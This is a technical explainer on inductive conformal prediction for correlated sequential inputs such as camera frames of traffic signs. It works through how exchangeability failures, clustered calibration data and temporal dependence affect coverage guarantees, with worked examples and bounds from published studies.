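# Inductive conformal prediction on sequential inputs: exchangeability and combining p-values over time

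## What inductive conformal prediction computes and what it assumes

Inductive conformal prediction (ICP) is a statistical method that turns a classifier's output into a set of possible labels and bounds the probability that the set misses the true label. For example, suppose a car approaches a traffic sign and its camera records the sign in 30 successive frames. A neural network labels each frame, perhaps as "speed limit 30" in most of them and as "speed limit 80" in a few early ones, where the sign is still small and blurred. The car's software must then select a label or report that the evidence is insufficient. The right choice depends on how reliable the label of a single frame is and how much evidence the 30 frames provide together.

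Pekala, Wang and Llorens (2014), in *Conformal predictors for online track classification*, called a sequence of measurements of one object a track. Boursinos and Koutsoukos (2022), in *Selective Classification of Sequential Data Using Inductive Conformal Prediction*, studied such sequences for traffic signs. They started from the fact that successive inputs to a car's perception network are correlated, whereas machine learning models usually assume independent draws from one distribution. Inductive conformal prediction (ICP) makes the slightly weaker assumption of exchangeability, but successive frames tend to violate that too.

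### From scores to a set of labels

The draft textbook *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates, 2026) traces inductive conformal prediction (ICP) to a 2002 paper by Papadopoulos and co-workers. ICP is a variant of "full" conformal prediction that takes less computation because it trains the model once, rather than retraining it for every candidate label of every new input. Statisticians mostly call it split conformal prediction, because its first step is to split the data.

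Inductive conformal prediction splits the labelled data into two parts. *Conditional validity of inductive conformal predictors* (Vovk, 2013) calls the part used to train the classifier the proper training set. The other part, the calibration set, is kept out of training because a model tends to fit its training examples better than new ones, so its errors on the training data would be too small for a fair comparison with its error on a new input.

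The user then chooses a nonconformity score s(x, y), a number that is large when input x and label y fit the training data poorly. One minus the probability that the classifier assigns to y is a simple choice. A score based on neighbours needs no probabilities: divide the distance from x to the nearest training example with label y by the distance to the nearest one with any other label. (Vovk uses this ratio the other way up, as a conformity score that is large when the fit is good, so the inequalities in his paper point the opposite way.)

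Each of the n calibration examples gets a score S₁, …, Sₙ, computed with its true label. The label of a new input x is unknown, so ICP tries every candidate y in turn and computes a conformal p-value for it:

p(y) = (1 + number of calibration scores Sᵢ with Sᵢ ≥ s(x, y)) / (n + 1)

The p-value is the share of calibration scores at least as large as the new score, except that 1 is added to both the numerator and the denominator. A small p-value means that very few calibration examples fit their own labels as badly as x fits y, which is evidence against y. The user picks a significance level ε, the error rate to tolerate, and the prediction set contains every label whose p-value exceeds ε.

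A calibration set of nine is far too small for real use, but it is small enough to work through by hand. Suppose the score is one minus the probability the classifier assigns to a label, and the nine calibration scores are 0.02, 0.05, 0.08, 0.11, 0.17, 0.24, 0.33, 0.48 and 0.71. A new frame arrives with three possible labels.

| Candidate label | Classifier's probability | Score | Calibration scores at least as large | p-value |
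|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speed limit 30 | 0.56 | 0.44 | 2 (0.48 and 0.71) | 3/10 = 0.3 |
| Speed limit 80 | 0.40 | 0.60 | 1 (0.71) | 2/10 = 0.2 |
| Stop | 0.04 | 0.96 | 0 | 1/10 = 0.1 |

At ε = 0.05 the set contains all three labels, because nine calibration scores can never produce a p-value below 0.1. At ε = 0.1 it contains both speed limits, because "stop" has a p-value of exactly 0.1 and drops out. At ε = 0.2 only "speed limit 30" remains, and at ε = 0.3 the set is empty. The p-values do not add up to one. The p-value of 0.3 for "speed limit 30" measures how unusual the frame would be if the sign did read 30, not the probability that it does.

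Many presentations skip the p-values. They sort the calibration scores, take the one at position (1 − ε)(n + 1), rounded up, and keep every label whose score does not exceed it. This gives the same set. In the example, the threshold at ε = 0.1 is the ninth score, 0.71, and the two speed limits pass. For a track, p-values are more useful because they preserve the strength of the evidence against each label, which a set at one fixed ε does not.

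*Assurance Monitoring of Cyber-Physical Systems with Machine Learning Components* (2020) applies the method, with a nearest-neighbour score, to a photograph of a left-turn sign. For ε from 0.001 to 0.003, the prediction set held four labels: "turn left", "turn right down", "turn straight right" and a slippery-road warning. From 0.003 to 0.018 it held only the first two, and from 0.018 to 0.1 only "turn left". A label leaves the set when ε reaches its p-value, so the p-values are roughly 0.003 for "turn straight right" and the slippery-road warning, roughly 0.018 for "turn right down", and more than 0.1 for "turn left", the correct label.

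As ε increases, a prediction set can lose the true label before it loses false ones. Gammerman and Vovk (2008), in *Hedging Predictions in Machine Learning*, give an example in which they use full conformal prediction to compute p-values for handwritten digits. One image of a 6 fits no digit well. Its p-value for 6 is 0.38%, and the two largest are 1.43% for 4 and 1.07% for 2. At ε = 1% the prediction set is therefore {2, 4}, which excludes the true label, and at ε = 5% it is empty. An empty set is a useful warning that the image resembles nothing in the data. Gammerman and Vovk build on this with two summary numbers, confidence and credibility, which matter when deciding whether to accept a prediction.

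### Why the true label usually stays in the set

The guarantee rests on a short argument about ranks. Write Sₙ₊₁ for the score of the new input with its true label, and suppose for the moment that no two scores are equal. All n + 1 scores come from the same function, and that function depends only on the proper training set. If the n + 1 examples are exchangeable, meaning that every order of them is equally probable, then so are the scores. The new score is therefore equally likely to be the largest of the n + 1, the second largest, and so on down to the smallest. When it is the k-th largest, exactly k − 1 calibration scores lie above it, and the true label's p-value is k/(n + 1). This is at most ε when k is at most ε(n + 1). Of the n + 1 equally likely ranks, ⌊ε(n + 1)⌋ meet that condition, where the brackets mean rounding down. Hence

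P(p-value of the true label ≤ ε) = ⌊ε(n + 1)⌋ / (n + 1) ≤ ε.

The inequality still holds when scores are tied, because the formula counts equal scores as "at least as large", so a tie can only raise the p-value. A p-value that satisfies the inequality for every ε is called valid. The prediction set excludes the true label exactly when that label's p-value is ε or less, which happens with probability at most ε.

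The argument does not require a good classifier, though the classifier's quality affects the size of the prediction sets. If the score is the same for every input and label, every label gets a p-value of 1 and the prediction set contains all of them, which is valid but useless. Without ties, the error rate is less than 1/(n + 1) below ε. Vovk describes a "smoothed" version that weights tied scores by a random number and has an error rate of exactly ε.

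The p-value formula adds one to both the numerator and the denominator because the new example belongs to its own comparison group. Its score is always at least as large as itself, so it counts once in each. Without these additions, the p-value would be the share of calibration scores at least as large as the new score, which is zero whenever the new score exceeds all the others. With nine calibration examples, this happens to the true label one time in ten. A p-value of zero removes the label from the prediction set at every ε, so a user who asked for one error in a thousand would get one in ten.

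In general, dropping the ones lets the error rate exceed ε by up to (1 − ε)/(n + 1). This excess is negligible with several thousand calibration examples and ε = 0.05, but it can be large relative to ε when ε is small. Angelopoulos and colleagues credit Phipson and Smyth with pointing out in 2010 that the same omission in permutation tests, which are closely related to ICP, can lead to extreme violations of the error rate. P-values of zero also cause problems for tracks, because a single zero decides the outcome of any rule that multiplies p-values across frames.

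Because of the correction, no p-value can be smaller than 1/(n + 1), so excluding any label takes at least 99 calibration examples at ε = 0.01 and 999 at ε = 0.001. Gammerman and Vovk's results on digits show this limit. The comparison group is the 7,291 training images plus the new one, so the smallest possible p-value is 1/7,292, or about 0.014%, and the smallest entries in their table are given as 0.01%.

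### Exchangeability and independence

Random quantities Z₁, …, Zₘ are exchangeable if their joint distribution stays the same under every reordering. Independent draws from one distribution are always exchangeable, but exchangeable draws need not be independent, as a two-draw example from Angelopoulos and colleagues shows. Each draw is 0 or 1, the pairs (0, 0) and (1, 1) have probability 1/8 each, and (0, 1) and (1, 0) have probability 3/8 each. Swapping the two draws leaves these probabilities unchanged, so the draws are exchangeable. They are not independent, because the second draw is 0 with probability 1/2 overall but only 1/4 when the first draw is 0.

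In that example, dependence makes successive draws more likely to differ. It can also make them more likely to match, as in Pólya's urn, which appears as an exercise in the same source. The urn starts with one black and one white marble, and each marble drawn at random is put back with another of the same colour. Every black draw therefore makes the next draw more likely to be black. The sequence black, black, white has probability 1/2 × 2/3 × 1/4 = 1/12. Black, white, black has probability 1/2 × 1/3 × 1/2 = 1/12, and white, black, black has the same probability. The probability of a sequence of a given length depends only on how many black draws it contains.

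Correlation alone does not break ICP. Suppose a team collects all its calibration images and the new image in one week, which may turn out foggy or clear, and the images are independent draws given the weather. If the weather is unknown, the images are correlated, because one foggy image makes the others more likely to be foggy too. But the weather affects them all alike, so the rank argument still holds. The argument fails when the new input has a special relation to some of the calibration examples or comes from different conditions than the calibration set did. It is likely to fail for a frame that follows a nearly identical frame.

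The exchangeability requirement also applies only to the calibration examples and the new input, given the training data. A network trained on synthetic or heavily edited images can still yield valid p-values, as long as the calibration images are of the same kind as those the car will encounter.

### What the guarantee averages over

The rank argument shows that the prediction set contains the true label with probability at least 1 − ε, a guarantee that Angelopoulos and colleagues call marginal coverage. This probability is an average over random draws of both the calibration set and the new input. A user who has one calibration set and one sign in view may want a guarantee for that particular case.

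A team draws the calibration set once and then deploys the system, so an unlucky draw affects every later prediction. For independent data without ties, if n is the number of calibration examples and (1 − ε)(n + 1) is a whole number, coverage varies across calibration sets exactly according to a Beta distribution with parameters (1 − ε)(n + 1) and ε(n + 1). Its mean is 1 − ε. With nine examples and ε = 0.1, its standard deviation is 9 percentage points, and about 13% of calibration sets give coverage below 80%. With 999 examples, the standard deviation falls to about 1 point. Vovk uses a bound of this type to show that running ICP at the stricter level ε − √(ln(1/δ)/(2n)) keeps the error rate of a deployed system at or below ε with probability 1 − δ. For ε = 0.1, δ = 0.05 and n = 1,000, the stricter level is about 0.061.

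This refinement needs independent data. If the data are only exchangeable, the distribution of the calibration scores may not approach the true one as n grows, so a large calibration set does not protect against an unlucky run. In the foggy-week example, a thousand images from that week still show only one kind of weather.

The bound on the average error rate may not hold for each class. An average error of 5% is compatible with a 50% error rate on a sign that makes up a tenth of all inputs and no errors on the rest, which is dangerous if that sign is "stop". Vovk shows that the bound holds for each class separately if the comparison is conditional on the label, so that the p-value for "stop" uses only the calibration images of stop signs. This requires more data, because every class now needs its own 99 examples before ICP can exclude it at ε = 0.01.

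No such repair exists for a particular input, so we cannot guarantee that the set for this image, with this glare on it, contains the true label with probability 95%. Vovk proves that no method can usefully guarantee this for every distribution unless the exact input has a positive probability of occurring, and no camera image recurs pixel for pixel. Angelopoulos and colleagues describe a predictor that ignores the image and returns all labels with probability 1 − ε and the empty set otherwise. It satisfies the guarantee for every image but gives the user no information. In practice, error rates may differ between glare, dusk and distance, and ICP controls only the average error rate across all inputs.

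The bound also applies to each new input separately. Suppose each of the car's 30 frames, taken alone, is exchangeable with the calibration images. At ε = 0.05, the expected number of frames whose prediction set misses the true label is then at most 1.5. But the misses can cluster. Every frame would still satisfy its bound if the sets missed the true label in all 30 frames of one track in twenty and in no frames of the others.

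### Selective classification and two meanings of coverage

A prediction set that contains two speed limits doesn't determine how fast the car should drive. A selective classifier either outputs a single label for an input or declines to answer. *Conjunction Subspaces Test for Conformal and Selective Classification* (2024) quotes a short definition of this approach as "classification with a rejection option". When the classifier declines, the car might wait for more frames or leave the decision to the driver.

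"Coverage" has different meanings in conformal prediction and selective classification. In conformal prediction, it is the probability that the prediction set contains the true label, and the word is used only in that sense from here on. In selective classification, it is the share of inputs on which the classifier gives an answer, which is called the acceptance rate here. The error rate among accepted predictions is called the risk. A system can have 95% coverage and a 30% acceptance rate if it answers only when the prediction set contains exactly one label and most of its sets contain several.

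## How correlated inputs violate exchangeability

In the traffic-sign study, ICP's error rate stayed within ε on separate images but exceeded it on sequences of frames. Boursinos and Koutsoukos attribute this to dependence between successive inputs. But correlated inputs can affect ICP in at least five ways, and not all of them raise the average error rate. Frames may resemble one another within the test stream, within the calibration set, or between the calibration and training sets. Scores may also change steadily as the car approaches the sign. Finally, computing each score from several frames makes neighbouring scores dependent even when the frames are independent.

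Correlated inputs can push average coverage below 1 − ε. They can also make the coverage observed on one test set, or with one calibration set, stray further from the average than expected from the number of frames. Some of the five cases have only one of these effects. The worked numbers below are calculated from invented tracks, and only figures attributed to a named study come from experiments.

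### Tracks as groups

*Distribution-Free Prediction Sets for Two-Layer Hierarchical Models* (Dunn, Wasserman and Ramdas, 2018) describes data that come in groups, such as repeated measurements of several patients. Each group has its own probability distribution, drawn at random from a common population of distributions, and the observations in a group are independent draws from that group's distribution. For traffic signs, each track is a group, and its distribution reflects the sign's condition, the light and the car's speed.

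*Distribution-free inference with hierarchical data* (Lee, Barber and Willett, 2023) uses a weaker assumption than exchangeability, called hierarchical exchangeability. The joint distribution must stay the same when whole groups are swapped or observations are reordered within a group. It may change when a single observation moves from one group to another.

ICP also requires that swapping a calibration frame with a frame from a new sign leave the joint distribution unchanged. Let A₁ and A₂ come from the same calibration track and B from a new sign. If the three frames were exchangeable, (A₁, A₂) would have the same joint distribution as (A₁, B). It does not, because two frames of one sign are more alike than frames of two different signs. Dunn and colleagues conclude more generally that an observation from a new group is not exchangeable with the pooled data once any group has contributed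 more than one observation.

*A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Time Series Forecasting* (Stocker, Małgorzewicz and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes grouped data, where an observation's index is only a label, from time series, where the order carries information. Traffic-sign tracks have features of both. Whole tracks are exchangeable with one another, but frames within a track, such as the first and the thirtieth, are not. The grouped-data model therefore fits tracks imperfectly.

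### Test frames that resemble one another

Suppose the calibration set contains one randomly chosen frame from each of many signs, while the test data consist of whole tracks. A random frame from a test track is then exchangeable with the calibration frames, so its prediction set misses the true label with probability at most ε. The expected share of misses over all test frames is also at most ε, because the expected value of a sum does not depend on whether its terms are correlated.

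Correlation between frames can widen the spread of the observed error rate. Suppose the true error rate is exactly 0.1 and a tester has 3,000 independent frames. The standard error of the observed error rate is √(0.1 × 0.9 / 3,000) = 0.0055, so the tester will usually see a rate between 8.9% and 11.1%. If the 3,000 frames are instead 100 tracks of 30, and ICP misses the true label either in every frame of a track or in none, there are only 100 independent outcomes. The standard error is then √(0.1 × 0.9 / 100) = 0.03, and the usual range is 4% to 16%. An observed error rate of 14% is therefore weak evidence of a violation at best with these tracks, although it would be overwhelming evidence if the frames were independent.

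Real tracks presumably lie somewhere between. If N is the number of test frames, m the number per track and ρ the correlation between errors on two frames of the same track, the variance of the observed error rate is

ε(1 − ε)/N × (1 + (m − 1)ρ).

Dividing N by the factor on the right gives the effective sample size, the number of independent frames that would give the same variance. For 100 tracks of 30 frames each, it is 100 at ρ = 1, about 194 at ρ = 0.5 and about 770 at ρ = 0.1. Even a weak correlation greatly reduces the effective sample size, because each frame partly repeats the 29 others in its track.

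Similarity between test frames can therefore make large chance deviations in the error rate on sequences more likely, but it cannot explain a rise in the expected error rate.

### Calibration frames that resemble one another

When the calibration set consists of tracks, the average and the spread of coverage can both get worse. Suppose there are 10 calibration tracks of 30 frames each, all the frames in a track have the same score, and no two tracks share a score. A new frame arrives from an eleventh track. ICP uses 300 calibration scores, so its smallest possible p-value is 1/301.

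The 11 tracks are exchangeable, so the new one has the highest score with probability 1/11. When it does, no calibration score is as large, and the true label's p-value is 1/301. If the new track has the second-highest score, 30 calibration scores are larger, and the p-value is 31/301, or about 0.103. At ε = 0.05, ICP therefore wrongly rejects the true label with probability 1/11, or about 9.1%, instead of 5%. At ε = 0.01 the probability is still 1/11, about nine times the error rate the user asked for.

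The cause is the "1 +" in the p-value formula, which counts the new frame as one more member of the comparison group when the new member is really a whole track. These 300 frames hold no more information than 10. A p-value computed over tracks would be at least 1/11, so it could not exclude anything at ε = 0.05.

The problem is worse when each class has its own calibration set. With 120 calibration frames of stop signs, ICP can exclude "stop" at ε = 0.01. If those frames come from only four tracks and the scores within each track are identical, a fifth stop sign has the highest score with probability 1/5, so ICP rejects its true label with that probability instead of at most 0.01.

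To bound the excess when scores within a track differ, suppose there are G calibration tracks with m frames each, and that all G + 1 tracks, including the new one, are hierarchically exchangeable.

If ICP rejects the true label of the new frame, at most εGm calibration scores are as large as that frame's score. Now add all m scores from the new track to the pool, whether or not the car has seen those frames yet. At most m of them are as large as the new frame's score. So the share of the whole pool that is at least as large is no more than

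(εGm + m) / ((G + 1)m) = ε + (1 − ε)/(G + 1).

Swapping tracks and reordering frames within a track can put any frame of the pool in the new frame's place, so every frame is equally likely to have a share this small. In any list of scores, at most a fraction t of the entries can have a share of t or less. The probability of rejecting the true label is therefore at most ε + (1 − ε)/(G + 1), and the excess over ε is at most (1 − ε)/(G + 1). The number of frames per track does not appear. (Keeping the added ones in the p-value formula lowers the limit on the excess by a factor of 1 − 1/m. It then vanishes when every track has one frame, as it should.)

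Lee and colleagues prove the same bound for a method that Dunn and colleagues call pooling, which averages the score distributions of the calibration groups. When the groups are tracks of equal length, this is ICP without the 1 added to the numerator and denominator of the p-value. The bound also holds for tracks of unequal length, provided each track has the same total weight.

The following table shows the calculation for tracks of 30 identical scores at ε = 0.05. The last two columns give the standard deviation of the error rate across calibration sets, in percentage points, assuming independent tracks or frames.

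| Calibration tracks | Frames | Average error rate | Upper limit from the bound | Spread with identical scores in each track | Spread with independent frames |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 300 | 9.1% | 13.6% | 8.3 | 1.3 |
| 20 | 600 | 4.8% | 9.5% | 4.5 | 0.9 |
| 50 | 1,500 | 5.9% | 6.9% | 3.3 | 0.6 |
| 100 | 3,000 | 5.0% | 5.9% | 2.1 | 0.4 |

The average error rate fluctuates because it can only be a multiple of 1/(G + 1), but it soon settles near ε. The spread around that average shrinks much more slowly, roughly in inverse proportion to the square root of the number of tracks. With 100 tracks the average is close to ε, but a particular system could easily have an error rate of 7%, and would keep it for as long as it used the same calibration set.

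Simulations suggest that the loss of coverage depends on how alike the scores in a group are. In one by Dunn and colleagues, each group had 100 observations, and the group means varied about as much as the observations within a group. Pooling fell short of its 90% coverage target with up to about 35 groups and came close to it with more. When the differences between groups were far larger than those within them, and one group had 200 times as many observations as any other, coverage was still about 5 percentage points too low with 20 or more groups. But in a regression problem where groups differed only in their slopes, coverage was close to the target for every number of groups tried, from 20 to 1,000.

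Lee and colleagues report 76.6% coverage against a target of 80% with 10 calibration groups of two, and 79.5% with 50 groups of five. Most of the shortfall probably arises because pooling omits the ones usually added to the numerator and denominator of a conformal p-value, rather than from grouping itself. Without those ones, 20 independent scores would give coverage of 16/21, or 76.2%, and 250 would give 200/251, or 79.7%.

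The car cannot directly add the earlier frames of the current track to the calibration set so that the new frame is compared with frames from the same track. *Generalized Hierarchical Conformal Prediction* (Mallick, Tchetgen Tchetgen and colleagues, 2026) explains that the number of observations available from the new group depends on when the prediction takes place, while the sizes of the other groups may arise in a different way, so the groups need not be exchangeable. The paper's method restores the symmetry by assigning the new group the size of a randomly chosen calibration group. But it also uses the true labels of the earlier observations, which are not available to a car that has not yet identified the sign.

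### Calibration frames with near-duplicates in the training set

Suppose a team shuffles all its frames, then puts five in six into the proper training set and the rest into the calibration set. A 30-frame track contributes about 25 frames to training and 5 to calibration, so nearly every calibration frame has a close copy among the training frames. With a nearest-neighbour score, the distance to the closest training example with the same label is almost zero, and so is the score. A frame of a new sign has no such copy and tends to score higher.

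This violates the condition that the calibration examples and the new input be exchangeable given the training data. The calibration scores are too small, which makes the new frame's p-values too small and pushes the error rate above ε. For example, if scores on new signs follow an exponential distribution and the copies make every calibration score 20% smaller, the error rate with a large calibration set is ε^0.8, which is 9.1% at ε = 0.05 and 2.5% at ε = 0.01.

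The duplicates lower average coverage, and adding more tracks in the same way does not fix this. They do not necessarily make coverage vary more than the clustering of calibration frames already does. The team can easily overlook the problem if it takes its test frames from the same shuffle, because those frames also have near-duplicates in the training set and the observed error rate may look right. The excess errors appear only when the car encounters signs that the network has never seen.

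Barber and Pananjady (2025) describe a milder form of the problem in *Predictive inference for time series*. When a model trains on the first part of a time series and calibrates on the rest, only the first few calibration points, which come just after the training data, may depend strongly on the trained score. Shuffling individual frames puts almost every calibration frame close in time to a training frame, so nearly all of them may have this dependence.

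Boursinos and Koutsoukos split their training data 5:1 without saying whether they kept tracks together. Their score uses the distance to the average of each class, so a single near-duplicate has less influence than it would on a nearest-neighbour score. The network that computes those distances could still have overfitted to the calibration signs.

### Scores that change along a track

A distant sign occupies few pixels, so early frames probably have higher scores than later ones. This breaks exchangeability within a track, even if the tracks are exchangeable with each other. Stocker and colleagues call a change in the distribution over time a distribution shift and consider it more serious than weak dependence. They argue that standard ICP is approximately valid for weakly dependent data with a stable distribution, but that result gives little assurance of validity when the distribution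 changes.

Tracks cause fewer problems than most shifting data because the same change recurs in every approach to a sign. If calibration and test tracks both run from far to near, a randomly chosen frame of a test track is still comparable with the pooled calibration frames, and the only loss in average coverage over whole tracks comes from clustering. But the errors may concentrate in the early frames. If ICP misses the true label in 25% of the first six frames of a track and in none of the other 24, the average error rate is still the intended 5% (ε = 0.05). The change along the track also does not increase the spread of the observed rate over whole tracks.

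A car that has to choose its speed by frame 12 faces a higher error rate, 12.5%, because half the frames it has seen come from the difficult stretch. The error rate also rises if a passing lorry hides the sign halfway through the approach, or if the calibration set contains too many close-ups. Average coverage therefore holds only for the mixture of distances in the calibration set. Boursinos and Koutsoukos calibrated on sequence frames together with separate images, a mixture that may differ from the one in their test sequences.

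Calibrating separately for each distance would help, as it does for each class. Angelopoulos and colleagues show that when each category of input is calibrated separately, the coverage guarantee holds in every category. For tracks, the categories could be ranges of image size, though each would need enough calibration tracks of its own.

### Scores computed from past frames

A score that uses several frames may not be exchangeable even when the frames are. Let W₀, W₁, W₂ and W₃ be independent single-frame scores from one continuous distribution, and let the new score be the sum of two consecutive ones:

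S₁ = W₀ + W₁, S₂ = W₁ + W₂, S₃ = W₂ + W₃.

If S₁, S₂ and S₃ were exchangeable, each would be the largest with probability 1/3. But S₂ is larger than S₁ only if W₂ exceeds W₀, and larger than S₃ only if W₁ exceeds W₃. These events are independent and each has probability 1/2, so S₂ is the largest with probability 1/4. By symmetry, S₁ and S₃ are each the largest with probability 3/8. With S₁ and S₂ as calibration scores, ICP at ε = 1/3 rejects the true label behind S₃ with probability 3/8. The newest score has an overlapping neighbour on only one side, so it is more likely to be the largest or smallest.

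Barber and Pananjady call a predictor that uses recent observations a predictor with memory, and note that memory worsens the violation of exchangeability that dependence already causes. Their opening simulation uses data with the same overlapping structure. Each error is the sum of t + 1 consecutive independent Gaussian variables, and the calibration points come directly before the test point. Coverage met the 90% target when t was zero and fell short in every other setting.

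Longer windows make neighbouring scores more correlated because the scores share more frames. If each score averages the last nine frames and the frames are independent, neighbouring scores share eight frames and have a correlation of 8/9. The correlation falls as the scores get further apart and reaches zero at nine frames. The average of many such scores has about nine times the variance it would have if the scores were independent. The observed error rate also varies more, though the increase is usually smaller, because an error depends only on whether a score passes a threshold.

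If the calibration windows come from other tracks, no calibration score shares a frame with the new one. But overlapping windows make the scores within each calibration track more alike, so average coverage and the spread can both worsen as they do with clustered calibration frames. A 30-frame track contains 22 full windows of nine frames, but at most three of them do not overlap. A hundred tracks yield 2,200 windowed scores, of which at most 300 share no frames with each other, and those 300 come from only 100 signs.

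## How much coverage is lost under temporal dependence

The effect of dependence on coverage is easiest to measure in one long stream, such as the readings of a fixed sensor. ICP calibrates on n consecutive inputs and then predicts the next one. Assume that the stream is stationary, meaning that every stretch of a given length has the same joint distribution wherever it starts. Neighbouring inputs may still be strongly correlated. This assumption separates the effect of dependence from the effect of changing conditions, although short traffic-sign tracks do not fit this description.

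Barber and Pananjady simulated a stream of this kind, a moving average in which each error sums t + 1 consecutive terms. Errors more than t steps apart share no term and are independent. Averaging a million runs per setting, they found a coverage loss that looked proportional to t/n, and they proved that the loss cannot exceed roughly that amount.

### The switch coefficient

The rank argument for exchangeable data relies on swapping the new score with a calibration score. In a correlated stream, that swap separates both scores from the neighbours they are correlated with. Barber and Pananjady instead cut the stream into two long pieces, discard a gap of τ scores between them, and compare two ways of joining the pieces.

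Take ten scores, of which S₁₀ is the new one, and a gap of τ = 3. Deleting S₄, S₅ and S₆ leaves

(S₁, S₂, S₃, S₇, S₈, S₉, S₁₀).

Deleting S₅, S₆ and S₇ and moving the later piece to the front gives

(S₈, S₉, S₁₀, S₁, S₂, S₃, S₄).

Each list is a run of three scores followed by a run of four, and three deleted scores separated the two runs in the stream. If each part of the stream is independent of everything more than three steps before it, the runs are independent and the two lists have the same distribution. But the last score is the new score S₁₀ in one list and the calibration score S₄ in the other.

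The switch coefficient Ψₖ(τ) is the total variation distance between the two lists when the last run has k scores. Total variation distance is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event, so it lies between 0 and 1. (When k is too large to leave room for two runs and a gap, both lists are single unbroken runs, and in a stationary stream the coefficient is zero.) Write Ψ̄(τ) for the average of Ψₖ(τ) over all n + 1 positions. If the score function is fixed in advance and uses only the current input, then

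coverage ≥ 1 − ε − min over τ of [τ/(n + 1) + Ψ̄(τ)].

The proof resembles the one for tracks. If ICP rejects the true label, the new score is among the ε(n + 1) largest of all n + 1 scores, and it remains among the ε(n + 1) largest after τ others are deleted. The probability that Sₖ, the last score in the other list, ranks this high differs from the new score's probability by at most Ψₖ(τ). If Sₖ does rank this high, putting the deleted scores back lowers its rank by at most τ places, so it is among the ε(n + 1) + τ largest of all the scores. At most ε(n + 1) + τ scores can rank there, so the probability for Sₖ, averaged over all positions k, is at most ε + τ/(n + 1). Adding the average switch coefficient gives the bound.

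A larger τ increases the first term but weakens the dependence between the runs. The bound holds for every τ, so one can choose the τ that makes it tightest. When the scores are distinct, coverage exceeds 1 − ε by at most the same amount plus a small rounding term.

### Numbers for a stream that forgets its past

Switch coefficients are hard to compute directly, so Barber and Pananjady relate them to a standard measure of dependence. The β-mixing coefficient β(τ) is the total variation distance between the actual stream with τ inputs removed and a version in which the parts before and after the gap are independent. In a stationary stream, no switch coefficient exceeds 2β(τ). If the score also uses the L previous inputs, the result becomes

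coverage ≥ 1 − ε − min over τ of [(τ + L)/(n − L + 1) + 2β(τ)].

For the moving-average stream, β(t) = 0, so with L = 0 the loss is at most t/(n + 1). If each error is a sum of nine terms, then t = 8, and with 1,000 calibration scores and a 90% target, coverage is at least 89.2%. With 10,000 scores, the loss is at most 0.08 percentage points.

In many streams, dependence on the past fades only gradually. If β(τ) were 0.9^τ, the best gap for 1,000 scores would be 51, and the loss would be at most 6.0 percentage points. For 10,000 scores, the best gap would be 73 and the limit would fall to 0.8 points. These limits do not shrink with ε, so a loss of 0.8 points, which is minor at ε = 0.1, would nearly double the error rate at ε = 0.01.

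A score with memory can lose a similar amount of coverage. If the score uses the current input and the eight before it, the bound on the loss for n = 1,000 is 8/993, or 0.8 percentage points, even when the inputs are independent. If the inputs are dependent up to eight steps apart, the bound doubles to 1.6 points. Training the score on an earlier part of the same stream raises the bound only slightly, from 0.80 to 0.89 points for a score without memory, 1,000 calibration inputs and dependence up to eight steps.

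The bound for tracks in the previous section was (1 − ε)/(G + 1) for G calibration tracks, whatever their length. The bound for streams has nearly the same form, because n/τ is roughly the number of separate stretches in the calibration data. In both cases, the possible loss is about one divided by the number of nearly independent pieces.

β-mixing can overstate the problem. In the foggy-week example, the images were exchangeable but shared the same weather, so even images far apart remained dependent and β(τ) never approached zero. The switch coefficients are all zero, however, and the bound in terms of them gives back the usual guarantee.

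### How sharp the bound is

The bound can be far above the actual loss. In the earlier example with sums of two neighbouring terms, ICP's error rate was 3/8 instead of 1/3, so coverage fell by 4.2 percentage points. The bound t/(n + 1) is 33 percentage points.

But no general bound based on β-mixing can be much smaller. Barber and Pananjady construct a stationary stream whose loss is at least (1 − ε)/4 times the bound. With a small probability, the scores in this stream climb one step at a time from a random starting point, on a scale so long that they almost never wrap round to the bottom; otherwise, they are independent. If the climbing case has a probability of 1%, the β-mixing bound at ε = 0.1 allows a loss of up to 4 percentage points. ICP rejects the true label in nearly every climbing stream and in 10% of the others, so its error rate is 10.9%, a loss of 0.9 percentage points. The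 example shows that the assumptions permit such a loss, but a sensor is unlikely to behave like this.

Earlier bounds were weaker for this kind of stream. According to Barber and Pananjady, a 2024 result by Oliveira and co-workers limits the loss to about √(τ/n) + 2β(τ), apart from logarithmic factors. With τ = 8 and n = 1,000, the square-root term alone is 8.9 percentage points, compared with 0.8 for τ/(n + 1). Halving the square-root term takes four times as many calibration scores, while halving τ/(n + 1) takes about twice as many. The improvement comes from a different proof, not a change to ordinary ICP.

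A 2023 bound by Barber, Candès, Ramdas and Tibshirani uses total variation distance to measure how much the distribution of the whole sequence changes when the new input is swapped with one earlier input. The bound works well when conditions drift slowly and neighbouring inputs are otherwise unrelated, but it can fail when neighbours are alike. If successive sensor readings never differ by more than a degree, a reading moved from elsewhere in the stream often stands out. The total variation distance is then close to 1, and the bound guarantees almost nothing, even though the actual loss of coverage may be small. Comparing lists with a gap removed avoids the problem because neither list has to look like an unbroken stream.

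Simulations support the view that short-range dependence reduces average coverage only slightly. In *Leave a Window Out*, Jiang, Barber and colleagues (2026) tested split conformal prediction on moving-average streams of 200 inputs, half for training and half for calibration. Coverage stayed close to the 90% target; the β-mixing bound for this design allows a loss of about 2.2 percentage points. On the same streams, the jackknife, which refits the model with one input left out each time instead of splitting the data, sometimes had coverage far below the target. The split method's robustness therefore does not automatically extend to related methods.

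Stocker and colleagues tested ICP on simulated series with 300 inputs each for training, calibration and testing. Coverage was close to 90% on three stationary processes, including one in which each value kept 80% of the previous one. When the mean of the series jumped by one standard deviation of the noise at the start of testing, coverage fell to about 84%. More calibration data from before the jump would not have helped. Coverage stayed near 90% with several methods that update the threshold or the calibration weights.

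### Streams that never mix

Some simple streams are not β-mixing. *Conformal Coverage for Time Series* (Zhai, Cheng and Wu, 2026) describes one in which each value is half the sum of the previous value and a coin flip (0 or 1). Doubling any value and dropping the whole-number part recovers the previous value exactly. Repeating this step recovers even the distant past from the present value, so β(τ) does not approach zero.

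For ICP, this hardly matters, because changing one coin flip alters the value k steps later by at most 1/2^(k+1). Zhai and colleagues therefore use a functional dependence measure, which records how much replacing one random input to the process changes its later values. For coverage, the relevant change is whether a score moves from one side of a threshold to the other. Let θₖ be the square root of the probability of such a move k steps later, taken at the worst threshold, and let Θ be the sum of all θₖ. If Θ is finite and n is large enough, average coverage differs from 1 − ε by at most

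2/n + 3(Θ²/(4n))^(1/3).

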